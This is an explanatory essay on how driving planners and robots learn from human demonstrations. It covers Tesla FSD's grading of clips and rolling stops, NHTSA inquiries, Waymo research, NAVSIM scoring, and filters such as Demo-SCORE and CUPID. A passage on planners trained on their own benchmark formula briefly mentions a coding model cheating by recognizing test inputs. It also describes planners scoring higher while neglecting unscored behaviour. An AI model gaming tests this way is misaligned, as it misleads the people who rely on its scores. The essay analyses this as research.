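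Tesla's standard may allow for this, since a driver can handle a situation well after someone else has made it dangerous. Tesla's fleet also produces corrections like Ross's when a customer takes over from FSD. But customers also take over for other reasons, so a takeover becomes a less reliable sign of a mistake as the software improves. In an example from Understanding AI, drivers take over once every 10 miles for reasons unrelated to safety. If the software makes a mistake every mile, about 90% of takeovers follow a mistake, but if it makes one every 1,000 miles, only 1% do.

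### The stop-sign problem

In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a 45-minute drive with version 12 of FSD, in which the network had replaced nearly all of the 300,000 lines of driving code. According to EV A2Z, a site about electric cars, Musk said the car had no line of code for giving cyclists room or stopping at a stop sign and was "just doing what people do".

During a livestreamed test drive of Tesla's FSD V12, Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the company's Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). Elon Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Even so, at one stop sign the car slowed but rolled over the painted line without stopping.

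The 0.5% could be a share of drivers or a share of passes through stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives it as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at all stop signs. That could be true even if drivers usually stop, since a driver who stops fully nine times out of ten has only a 0.5% chance of doing so at 50 signs in a row. But if only 0.5% of passes include a full stop, graders have a much harder job. The table assumes that graders accept every full stop and reject some share of the rolling stops.

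| Rolling stops that graders reject | Full stops in the training data, if 0.5% of passages were full stops | Full stops in the training data, if 90% of passages were full stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 33.4% | 99.9% |

If only 0.5% of clips show a full stop and graders remove 99% of the rolling stops, about two thirds of the remaining clips will still show rolling stops. A model that imitated those clips faithfully would also roll through about two thirds of the time.

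Graders also probably wouldn't catch so many. They are drivers, and if nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, most graders probably do too. Musk's standard doesn't obviously help. An Uber passenger is unlikely to deduct a star because the car rolled through an empty junction at two miles an hour, and a passenger in a hurry may prefer it. On a test drive in April 2023, Musk tapped the accelerator because the car was yielding too much at a four-way stop.

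A clip of a bad driving habit may give a grader no reason for concern, because other people's caution can make the habit look safe. A commuter who reads Understanding AI estimated that only about half of drivers stop at the stop sign in one right-turn lane. Pedestrians there have learned to be wary of turning cars, so the drivers who roll through see no harm come of it, and neither would a grader watching the recording.

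Musk's remark about special training suggests that graders had been accepting clips with rolling stops, since the planner would otherwise have already learned to make full stops. Tesla has not described the special training, which may have been just a stricter filter. The simplest filter would keep only clips in which the car's speed reaches zero before the line, which software can check without a grader. If drivers make a full stop at one stop sign in 200, engineers would have to search two million stop-sign encounters to find 10,000 full stops, which is feasible with a fleet of nearly two million cars.

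Musk and Elluswamy presented the rolling stop as normal driving that regulation forbids. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says it increases the risk of a crash. So before a process filter can remove the habit, someone has to decide whether sound driving means obeying the law or doing what experienced drivers do, and graders can't settle that by studying the clips more carefully.

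Tesla's main measure of progress could have the same blind spot as its graders. Musk told the team to maximize the number of miles that cars traveled between human interventions. A supervising driver who habitually rolls through stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car does the same, and may well press the accelerator when it makes a full stop.

### What labelers were told to overlook

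Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labelers, and some said the company told them to ignore signs that prohibit U-turns or right turns on red, so that the system would not learn to follow them, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes one labeler's explanation: "we want to train it to drive like a human would". A labeler under such instructions might recognize a violation and still accept the clip. It isn't clear, though, whether the same instructions governed the choice of customers' clips for the planner.

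Reuters (2026) published accounts in May from nine former labelers and a former self-driving engineer. By then the labelers were also reviewing FSD's own driving, so some of the mistakes they saw were made by a model that had learned from people. Five of them said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a low priority. One described a car going 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Four said Tesla often started new labeling projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. If so, habits that people don't bother to film, such as rolling gently through a stop sign, would get less attention. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

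In its application to European regulators, Tesla describes FSD as a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". The company also asks for permission to let the car exceed the speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. To support this request, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen samples in which FSD was speeding, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases it went no faster than the median car around it. This comparison is reasonable on a highway, where a car moving much more slowly than the traffic can also be dangerous. But the standard is how other people drive, so a car speeding past a school along with everyone else would still meet it.

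Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. It acknowledges that this comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD together with the person supervising it, and wouldn't show how much the graders had contributed.

### NHTSA's recall and inquiries

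The best-known dispute over rolling stops in Teslas was about an option that engineers had deliberately programmed, not behavior learned by imitation. The option let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, according to posts collected by Observational Epidemiology (2022). After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled the feature and removed it through a software update in February 2022, as Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* describes. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, adds that later versions sometimes stop twice, once at the line and again where the view is better.

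NHTSA's later inquiry covers the period in which FSD learned from people. In October 2025 the agency began investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, which it estimated was in 2.88 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). By December it had 62 complaints, 14 reports that Tesla had to file under a standing order on crashes, and 4 media reports, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The violations it listed include running red lights, entering opposing lanes and going straight from turn-only lanes, but not rolling stops.

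For each crash, the letter asks Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and records whether the car perceived the signals correctly and what it planned to do. The timeline could show whether a car missed a red light or detected it and went anyway. Tesla told NHTSA that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for employees to check by hand, and it obtained an extension to February 23, 2026 for parts of its answer.

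In March 2026, NHTSA moved a separate inquiry, into crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, to a more advanced stage. In May, Reuters counted four active investigations of FSD and the older Autopilot system, including the one into traffic violations. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the agency was also reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which covers about 1,000 vehicles. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more deadly crashes from federal records that are only partly public.

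None of this shows that a car copied a violation from people. The labelers in Reuters' report described FSD failing to stop for school buses. Most drivers stop for them, so the cause seems more likely to be a failure of perception or too few training examples. Speeding looks more like a human habit, but one former labeler said that cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles an hour after Tesla introduced "Mad Max," a mode for more aggressive driving.

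Even a crash at a stop sign is hard to trace back to the human driving in the training data. In September 2026, Lambert reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 had run a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but Lambert calls the system "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", which leaves open whether the learned planner was driving. If it was, the car may have failed to detect the sign, or it may have learned from customers' driving to roll through stop signs. To find out which, investigators would need the car's perception log and the training clips. Ideally, they would also test a second planner trained without any rolling stops to see whether it ran the sign too, but only Tesla has the data to train one.

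## Driving planners trained on scored trajectories and written reasons

Well-driven clips, like those Tesla's graders chose, rarely show a driver recovering from trouble. The self-driving company Waymo had the same problem with its own expert drivers in 2018. *Learning to Drive* explains that nobody wants a driver to climb a curb or nearly hit someone just to teach a neural network. Researchers have since filled the gap by generating paths that nobody drove and scoring them with a formula, so what counts as good driving depends heavily on that formula.

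### Waymo's artificial mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous driving to predict the car's path for the next two seconds from a map-like view from above. With behavior cloning alone, the network did well in simulated tests of stop signs, red lights and lane following. But in 20 tests that started the car off-center on a curve, with different positions and speeds, it never got back into its lane. It also hit a parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

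A clone fails this way because its small errors carry the car to places where the expert never drove. The data contain no example of what to do there, so the errors grow.

To supply examples of recovery, Bansal and colleagues altered recorded drives. They kept the start and end of a short stretch, moved the car in the middle by up to half a meter along each axis, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then used a curve-fitting program, rather than a human driver, to produce a smooth path from the displaced position back to the original end point.

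Some of the altered paths ran off the road or through other vehicles. The team kept these because it had also added two training penalties, one for how much the car's predicted position overlapped with other objects and one for how much it overlapped with ground outside the road. The real recordings contained no collisions, so the altered paths supplied cases where the penalties applied. Altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. In the final version, training also ignored the imitation target in a random half of the examples and relied on the penalties and other supporting losses.

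With altered paths alone, the network recovered only in the slower half of the curve tests. The final version recovered in all of them and hit the parked car in only 10% of tests. It also drove more boldly, and in the two tests with the largest speed difference, it tried to pass a slow car and grazed the edge of the road. With 20 tests per situation, these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

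The plain clone drove much worse than the final network, yet it predicted the expert's path more accurately on ordinary recorded drives. Closeness to the human demonstration was therefore a misleading measure of driving ability, and later researchers looked for a better one.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Four years later, another Waymo team let the network make its own mistakes in simulation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behavior cloning with reinforcement learning by training a policy to maximize

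E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)].

In the first term, the policy drives in a simulator and collects a reward R at each step, with γ making later steps count less. The reward is zero in normal driving and negative when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge, so it penalizes near misses as well as crashes. The second term is ordinary behavior cloning on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, weighted by λ.

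On the hardest 1% of test scenes, the combined method crashed or left the road in 2.6% of runs, compared with 5.8% for behavior cloning and 4.2% for a stronger imitation method that also trains in simulation. Across all scenes, though, the stronger imitation method failed slightly less often than the combined method.

The combined method also made less progress, covering 88% of the human's distance along the route, compared with 98% for the behavior-cloned car. R did not reward progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for it, the car went considerably farther with little loss of safety, but a large reward made the driving worse. R also omitted traffic rules. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, the combined planner had seven crashes after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, and the stronger imitator had none.

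Other drivers on the road can also supply missing situations. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, used the cars around a test vehicle as extra demonstrators. Their method favors cars that turn a lot but doesn't check whether they drove well. They report fewer collisions overall. With 1,000 training scenarios, however, strongly favoring turns raised the collision score from 83.0 to 85.9 but lowered the score for staying on the drivable road from 92.5 to 83.0. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, judge that adding altered data reduces but doesn't eliminate the drift of imitation-trained planners.

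### How NAVSIM scores a path

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that scores a planned path by what would happen if a car followed it. The planner receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score combines five components, each between 0 and 1.

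| Component | How the benchmark measures it | What it mainly judges |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | Result |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 | Result |
| Progress (EP) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner achieves | Result |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would soon have hit something by holding its speed and heading, otherwise 1 | Conduct |
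| Comfort (C) | Whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits | Conduct |

The formula is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12,

and researchers usually multiply it by 100. Hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road brings the whole score to zero.

Time to collision and comfort count as measures of conduct because a path can lose points on them and still end well. A car that follows too closely and avoids a crash by luck loses points under this score but would pass a crash filter. However, all five components are calculated from the car's movement, so a driver who keeps a safe distance while reading a message scores the same as an attentive one.

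The human drivers in the recordings average 94.8 overall, and nearly all the points they lose are for progress, where they average 87.5. The benchmark measures progress against PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the exact positions of the objects around it. The humans therefore lose points for not going as far as a planner with a lower overall score than theirs. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) lists PDM-Closed's scores as 99.9 for progress, 94.6 for collisions and 89.1 overall.

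Dauner and colleagues drop every scene in which the human scores below 80 from both the training and the test data. They do this to ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution and to remove faulty labels, such as a misplaced car outline that makes the human appear to hit the car. (They also drop scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading.) The 80-point cutoff filters human demonstrations and fixes part of the humans' result in advance. A human who hit something would score at most 50, and one who failed on time to collision would score at most 7/12, or 58. The humans' perfect averages on collisions, drivable area and time to collision therefore follow from the filter, and only their progress and comfort scores could vary.

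The original score also doesn't account for stop signs or traffic lights. A rolling stop covers more ground in four seconds than a full stop, so it can score higher. If a full stop cut a car's progress from 1 to 0.6, its score would fall from 100 to 83.

A second version of the benchmark, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), fixes some of this. It adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and a second kind of comfort, but not stop signs. It also tests recoveries by rendering what the cameras would have seen from up to two meters to either side of the human's path. One imitation-trained planner scored 61.0 on rendered views from the original positions and 44.2 on the displaced ones, so the gap that Waymo found in 2018 remains.

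The new version also waives a penalty if the human broke the same rule in the same scene. This is sensible when the human briefly crossed into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. But it can also hide mistakes the planner learned from human drivers, since those would show in the scenes where the human made them too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the risk, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

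### DriveSTA

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) uses the NAVSIM score to make new demonstrations for a planner called DriveSTA. A recording contains only one path per scene, even when several would have been fine. For each of 103,263 scenes, a program smoothly bends the human's path so that the car ends up farther ahead, farther back or to one side. It then simulates thousands of these paths and scores each one. Of the paths it kept, about 49% scored 100 and 34% scored zero, although all of them were variations on a path that a person had driven safely.

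To become a training target, a path must score at least 95 and have full marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and driving direction. It must also differ from the scene's other targets by at least 25 centimeters on average. The search produced 2.61 million targets in 95,998 scenes. In the other 7,265 scenes, the planner had only the human's path to copy.

Failed paths are also useful for training. DriveSTA proposes 64 paths, adjusts each of them, and picks one with a separate scoring network. It learns what to propose from the human path and the high-scoring targets, while the scoring network learns what to reject from paths of every quality, including crashes. The scoring network could hardly learn this if an outcome filter had already removed the failures.

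In 55% of the scenes with targets, at least one target outscored the human. This may reflect more progress rather than a broad improvement on human driving, because where humans scored below 95, nearly all the points they lost were for progress. The best target beat the human by 4.65 points on average. Progress makes up 5/12 of the score, so if it supplied the whole gain, the best target's progress score would be about 11 points higher than the human's.

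The finished planner shows the same pattern. The table compares it with the humans, PDM-Closed, and TransFuser, an older planner trained by imitation.

| | Human | TransFuser | PDM-Closed | DriveSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 99.2 |
| Drivable area | 100 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 96.8 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 | 86.9 | 100 |
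| Progress | 87.5 | 79.2 | 99.9 | 92.9 |
| **Total** | 94.8 | 84.0 | 89.1 | 95.1 |

DriveSTA is far better than the older imitator on every component that had room to improve. It also scores slightly higher than the humans, but only because it goes farther. Under the scoring formula, going farther can make up for failed scenes. A simpler version of DriveSTA, without the adjustment step, scored 94.76, level with the humans, even though it scored zero in 1.86% of scenes, or about 226 of 12,146. A zero nearly always means that the car hit a road user or left the road. These scenes are harder than ordinary driving, so 1.86% isn't an estimate of how often the car would crash on ordinary roads. Still, few people would consider a driver with that record as good as one with a clean record.

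Adding the new targets to the simpler version, with the rest of the training unchanged, raised its score by 0.64 points. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result from repeated tests on the benchmark. When Dauner and colleagues retrained TransFuser from different random starting points, its score varied with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, so the 0.64-point gain could be due to luck. The evidence is better for the adjustment step, where replacing the human path with the screened targets and limiting how far each correction could reach together raised the score from 93.2 to 94.7.

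With another 129,409 synthetic scenes, DriveSTA reached 95.6, the highest score in the comparison.

### Training on the formula that does the grading

DriveSTA learns from the same formula that is used to score it, so a higher score could come from gaps in the formula as well as from better driving. The winner of the first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, also learned from the benchmark's scoring, by training a network to predict the component scores and using the predictions to choose a path. It reached 91.3, more than seven points above TransFuser.

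Researchers have measured these planners neglecting whatever the training score leaves out, though none of them cheats the way a coding model does when it recognizes the test inputs. The second version of NAVSIM checks whether successive plans agree with each other, because a car that keeps revising its path gives a jerky ride. DriveSTA never trained on that component. When Rao and colleagues added the synthetic scenes, its total score on the hardest test rose from 50.8 to 56.1, while agreement between plans in the displaced scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3. The rule-based PDM-Closed had a similar weakness. It led that test's leaderboard in March 2026 with 56.6 but scored only 29.7 for agreement in the displaced scenes.

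The benchmark's designers don't claim the formula is complete, but they say it predicts driving much better than the older measure, distance from the human's path, and that they can add components as gaps appear. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners in a simulator where each planner keeps reacting to the results of its own driving. The new score explained 80% of the variation in how well they drove there, while distance from the human's path explained almost none. They make no claim about real roads.

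That comparison may be too favorable to planners like DriveSTA. Its 46 learned planners came from two older design families. A score can track driving quality less well among planners that trained on it than among planners that didn't, just as practice papers lose their value as a measure once students have memorized them.

The best evidence that DriveSTA's gains are real comes from HUGSIM, a separate simulator in which each action changes what the cameras see next. DriveSTA averaged 44.0 there, against 39.4 for the runner-up trained on similar data. The test is only partly independent, because HUGSIM's score multiplies the share of the route completed by a measure built from the same collision, road, time-to-collision and comfort components. The gain also wasn't uniform, because the adjustment step lowered scores in the most extreme scenes.

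### Written reasons

A planner can score well while relying on the wrong cue. In recorded driving, a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down. Bansal and colleagues realized that a network could learn to stop because the car was slowing, without using the sign. Such a network would never begin to slow when driving on its own. The researchers hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples. In simulation, the car then stopped at stop signs but drove on when the signs were erased from the map. Waymo concluded more broadly that engineers need to know why an expert acted and what the expert was reacting to, which more recordings alone can't show.

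Some newer datasets try to give the reason in words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning and then produces a path. The paper criticizes earlier datasets for vague reasons, such as that the car should be cautious and watch out for something. It calls for reasons that link a specific driving decision to a cause.

Specific reasons are easier to check than vague ones. If a label reads "slow down because the van ahead is reversing", a reviewer can check whether the car slowed, whether the van was reversing, and whether the van was visible before the braking began. A label like "be cautious near the van" would pass review no matter what the driver did.

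But passing those checks doesn't show that the van was the driver's reason, because a person or a model has to infer the reason afterwards from the recording. A planner trained on this data copies its movements from the driver and its explanations from whoever wrote the label. Hindsight can mislead that writer, as it misled the students who rated the surgeon's decision. If a child steps off the curb two seconds after the driver brakes, the child will seem the obvious cause, even if the driver was slowing for a junction. Hiding the later video from the writer would prevent this error. But if the child and the junction were both in view when the driver braked, that clip alone can't show which one the driver was braking for. Many clips together might, by showing whether drivers brake just as hard at the same junction when no child is there.

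A wrong guess about why the driver braked can still teach good driving, because engineers want the car to brake for a child whether or not the driver did. How much to trust the guess depends on how well the person or model that wrote it understands driving. It matters more whether the trained planner acts on the reasons it writes, and engineers can test this the way Bansal and colleagues did with stop signs. If the planner writes that it is braking for a child, engineers can remove the child from the simulated scene and see whether the planner still brakes.

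A planner trained with written reasons might drive better than one trained on the same drives without them only because writing gives it more computation before it acts. A third planner, trained on equally long reasons shuffled between scenes, would help separate the effect of that extra computation from the effect of the reasons' content.

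## Robot demonstrations that all succeed but teach unequally well

Researchers who teach robots by demonstration usually discard failed attempts before training, so an outcome filter has nothing left to remove. Robots can still learn far more from some of the remaining demonstrations than from others. Some researchers look for the useful ones by training a robot on all of them and tracing its failures back to particular demonstrations. Others score the demonstrator's movements directly, which requires fewer resources but has led to errors that are easy to miss.

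### The robomimic operators

Much of this research uses a set of human demonstrations called robomimic, which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Two experienced operators, two adequate ones and two beginners steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones. In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, and the robomimic website lists all 300 demonstrations of a task as successful.

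Mandlekar and colleagues trained networks on different operators' demonstrations. The table shows their results for Square with a plain behavior-cloning network, which sees only the current situation, and with one that also remembers recent steps.

| Demonstrations used | Average length in steps | Success, plain network | Success, network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by experienced operators | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
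| 100 by adequate operators | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 by beginners | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 200 by experienced operators and beginners | 271 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Beginners took nearly twice as long as experienced operators, and a plain network trained on their demonstrations succeeded well under half as often as one trained on the experienced operators' demonstrations. But whether it helped to discard the beginners' demonstrations depended on the network. Adding them to the experienced operators' data hurt the plain network but helped a network with memory, which improved in all four comparisons of this kind. Perhaps a network with memory can use recent movement to distinguish a hesitant operator from a decisive one and copy each consistently, while a plain network blends the two.

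An outcome filter can help when a dataset contains failures, as another robomimic set shows. One experienced operator recorded 100 pairs of Can demonstrations, placing the can correctly in one demonstration of each pair and tossing it out of reach in the other. The network with memory succeeded 70% of the time after training on all 200 demonstrations. It can learn the task almost perfectly from 100 good demonstrations alone.

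### Demo-SCORE

Chen and colleagues start from a set of successful demonstrations and use the robot's own failures to decide which ones to drop. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has five steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies of the network at evenly spaced points during training.
2. Have each copy attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed. The main simulated experiments used four copies and 100 attempts by each.
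3. Train one small classifier on the attempts of each copy except the last. Given the robot's position at a single moment, a classifier estimates the probability that the moment comes from a successful attempt. Keep the classifier that best predicts the results of the last copy.
4. Apply that classifier to every moment of each original demonstration and average its estimates.
5. Keep the demonstrations whose average is above a threshold, and train a new policy on them.

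In symbols, the method keeps a demonstration of T steps if

(1/T) Σₜ q(success | sₜ) > γ,

where q is the classifier's estimate and γ is its average estimate over the robot attempts it trained on. Testing the classifiers on a different copy's attempts matters because a classifier can memorize the quirks of one copy. Without this check, the final policy's success rate on a simulated peg task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

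On that task, a policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 79.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried the loop of running, filtering and retraining described earlier, adding the robot's successful attempts to the full set of demonstrations, which raised the success rate to 88.2%. This method filters the robot's attempts by outcome, but the robot still copies the demonstrations that led to its failures. With Demo-SCORE, the robot succeeded 94.4% of the time, failing about half as often as it did with the loop.

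In the peg task, Chen and colleagues mixed 100 or 200 human demonstrations with others from programs that gripped the nut differently, so Demo-SCORE was partly sorting demonstrations by source. Their tests on real two-armed robots used only human demonstrations. Across four tasks, such as putting a spoon in a rack, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, and by almost 30 on average. With 30 trials per policy, a 15-point gain on one task could be luck, but the average gain probably isn't. On a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the success rate rose from zero to 20%.

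Demo-SCORE tended to discard demonstrations in which the operator approached a strawberry from above or picked up a marker by the edge of its cap. A person can make these grips work, and a reviewer would have little reason to object to them, but the robot often failed when copying them.

Demo-SCORE therefore judges a demonstration by how well the learner does later, a third criterion separate from the demonstrator's result and conduct. By this criterion, the same recording can be good for one robot and bad for another. The beginners' demonstrations in robomimic, for example, hurt one network and helped the other.

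The criterion still depends on how engineers measure the robot's success. Some operators dropped the spoon into the rack from above. Demo-SCORE would keep those demonstrations if the robot could repeat the drop reliably, even if it handled the spoon roughly. Like an outcome filter, it can therefore let through mistakes and cheats that the robot picks up from the demonstrations.

### CUPID

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use the same criterion but try to measure each demonstration's effect on the learner directly. They estimate how the robot's success rate would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Retraining the robot once for every demonstration would be very slow, so they rely on influence functions, a statistical tool that uses a trained network's gradients to predict the effect of changing its training data.

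The robot first attempts the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on real hardware. Each attempt τ gets a result R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of a demonstration ξ is then

Ψ(ξ) = average over τ of [ R(τ)/H × Σ Σ A((s′,a′), (s,a)) ],

where H is the number of steps and the sums pair every step (s′,a′) of the attempt with every step (s,a) of the demonstration. A measures how much extra training weight on the demonstrator's action would raise the log-probability of the action the robot took. A demonstration gains points for encouraging actions that appear in successful attempts and loses points for encouraging actions that appear in failures. The derivation uses the same mathematics as REINFORCE, but here the signal ranks demonstrations instead of adjusting the policy. Engineers still have to decide how many to keep.

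On robomimic, Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with DemInf, which favors demonstrations that are varied overall but whose actions are easy to predict from the situation. DemInf kept more of the demonstrations from skilled operators, but policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected did as well or better. Demo-SCORE was relatively ineffective on these data because the robot passed through similar positions whether it succeeded or failed. This is a reason for caution about Demo-SCORE's results on the peg task, where the programs used visibly different grips.

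A test with a real robot shows how a sensible measure of quality can rate the wrong demonstrations higher. The task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The operator slid the bin into place in two thirds of the demonstrations, and picked it up and moved it first in the rest. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot had learned only to slide, so it failed every time. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations lower in quality, so it didn't help. Demo-SCORE needs at least one success to learn from, so it couldn't run. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after retraining, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

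CUPID had an advantage in this test because it used attempts with the altered bin. An operator who had known about the change could have recorded different demonstrations. The result is still useful because engineers often learn about such changes only when a robot starts failing.

In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background, so the robot tended to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, even when there was a book on top, which then fell. Demo-SCORE associated the failures with the stacked book. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations that paired horizontal pulls with a white background, and removing them raised the number of successes from 11 to 21 in 25 trials (44% to 84%).

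Filtering doesn't always help, even with a good measure. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration for robomimic's Square task made the policy worse. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the easiest task, lifting a small cube.

### Scoring the movement itself

Running a half-trained robot dozens of times is slow and can damage things, so several teams have looked for signs of quality in the demonstrations alone. These methods filter by process, but they are based on how the arm moves, not the reasons for its movements.

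*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) looks for stretches in which the demonstrator makes too little progress. It trains a network to estimate the time between two images from a demonstration. If the images are two seconds apart but the network estimates half a second, that stretch is 1.5 seconds behind schedule. SCIZOR drops the worst steps from training and also removes near-duplicates. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, most of the stretches it identified as slow contained slow movement, pauses, or failures such as missed grasps. Because it filters individual steps, it can drop a missed grasp and keep the recovery that follows.

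SCIZOR raised success by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic and by 32.9 points on a set of real-robot recordings in which people took over from a policy when it went wrong. Those recordings therefore included some of the robot's own behavior as material to copy. Removing duplicates accounted for a good part of the larger gain. The method assumes that tasks progress steadily, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would misjudge steps such as stirring food or waiting for food to cook.

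Other teams use smoothness, because skilled people tend to move smoothly and beginners make many small corrections. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, explain why smoother data might help by splitting a policy's average squared error into two parts:

E‖π(s) − a‖² = E‖π(s) − μ(s)‖² + E[Var(a|s)].

Here π(s) is the policy's action, a is the demonstrator's, and μ(s) is the demonstrators' average action in situation s. Training can shrink the first term, but only a change in the data can reduce the second, which measures how much the demonstrators disagree in the same situation. Dropping jerky demonstrations should reduce that disagreement, but it also leaves less data. Demonstrations can also be consistent and still wrong, as in the recycling-bin test, where the consistent ones were the ones that failed.

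Kulkarni and colleagues tested two measures. Spectral arc length, or SAL, breaks the arm's speed over time into frequencies and penalizes a jagged spectrum. Trajectory-envelope distance, or TED, fits smooth curves to the arm's path and measures how far the path strays from them. TED starts a new curve whenever the gripper opens or closes, so it doesn't penalize the abrupt changes a grasp requires.

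| Task | Demonstrations kept | Success, all data | Success, SAL | Success, TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport (two simulated arms hand over a hammer) | 50 of 300 | 39% | 55% | 46% |
| Square (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 76% | 72% | 75% |
| Tool Hang (simulated) | 100 of 200 | 63% | 71% | 58% |
| Push Block (real robot) | 100 of 200 | 68% | 84% | 88% |

The 16-point gain on Transport came from one sixth of the data. SAL also seems to have done more than find the best operators, because training on all 50 demonstrations by the two experienced operators gave only 42%. On Push Block, random sets of 100 demonstrations averaged 59%, so the choice of demonstrations mattered. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, keeping the shortest demonstrations. They acknowledge that a smooth demonstration can still be a poor one, and assume that someone has already removed the failures.

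### When the score measures something else

*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested whether SAL measures more than duration. On robomimic's Can task, SAL ranked a demonstration by an experienced operator above one by a beginner 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking by duration alone did slightly better, at 96%. SAL adds up contributions from more frequencies when a recording is longer, so the same movement at half the speed gets a worse score. Among demonstrations of similar duration, SAL's figure fell to 63%, which is not clearly better than chance with only 40 demonstrations. The same drop occurred on the Square task.

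In Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, the proposed measure has a more basic problem. It adds up the power of the arm's position signal at every frequency, on the theory that jerky movement adds power at high frequencies. But by a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, that total is

W = T × Σₜ |x(t)|²,

where T is the number of steps and x(t) is the arm's position. Putting the positions in random order would make the movement wildly jerky and leave W unchanged. As published, the formula measures how long the demonstration lasts and how far the arm is from the origin of the coordinate system. It still picks out skilled operators well. After removing half of the Can demonstrations, Sojib and colleagues were left with an average skill label of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 2.37 for DemInf and 2.67 for a perfect choice.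 The likely reason is that beginners are slow.

Filtering out slow demonstrations can be useful when the slowness comes from clumsiness, but it also discards good demonstrations in which the person had a reason to be slow. Similarly, a filter on harsh braking would discard a drive in which the driver braked hard for a child.

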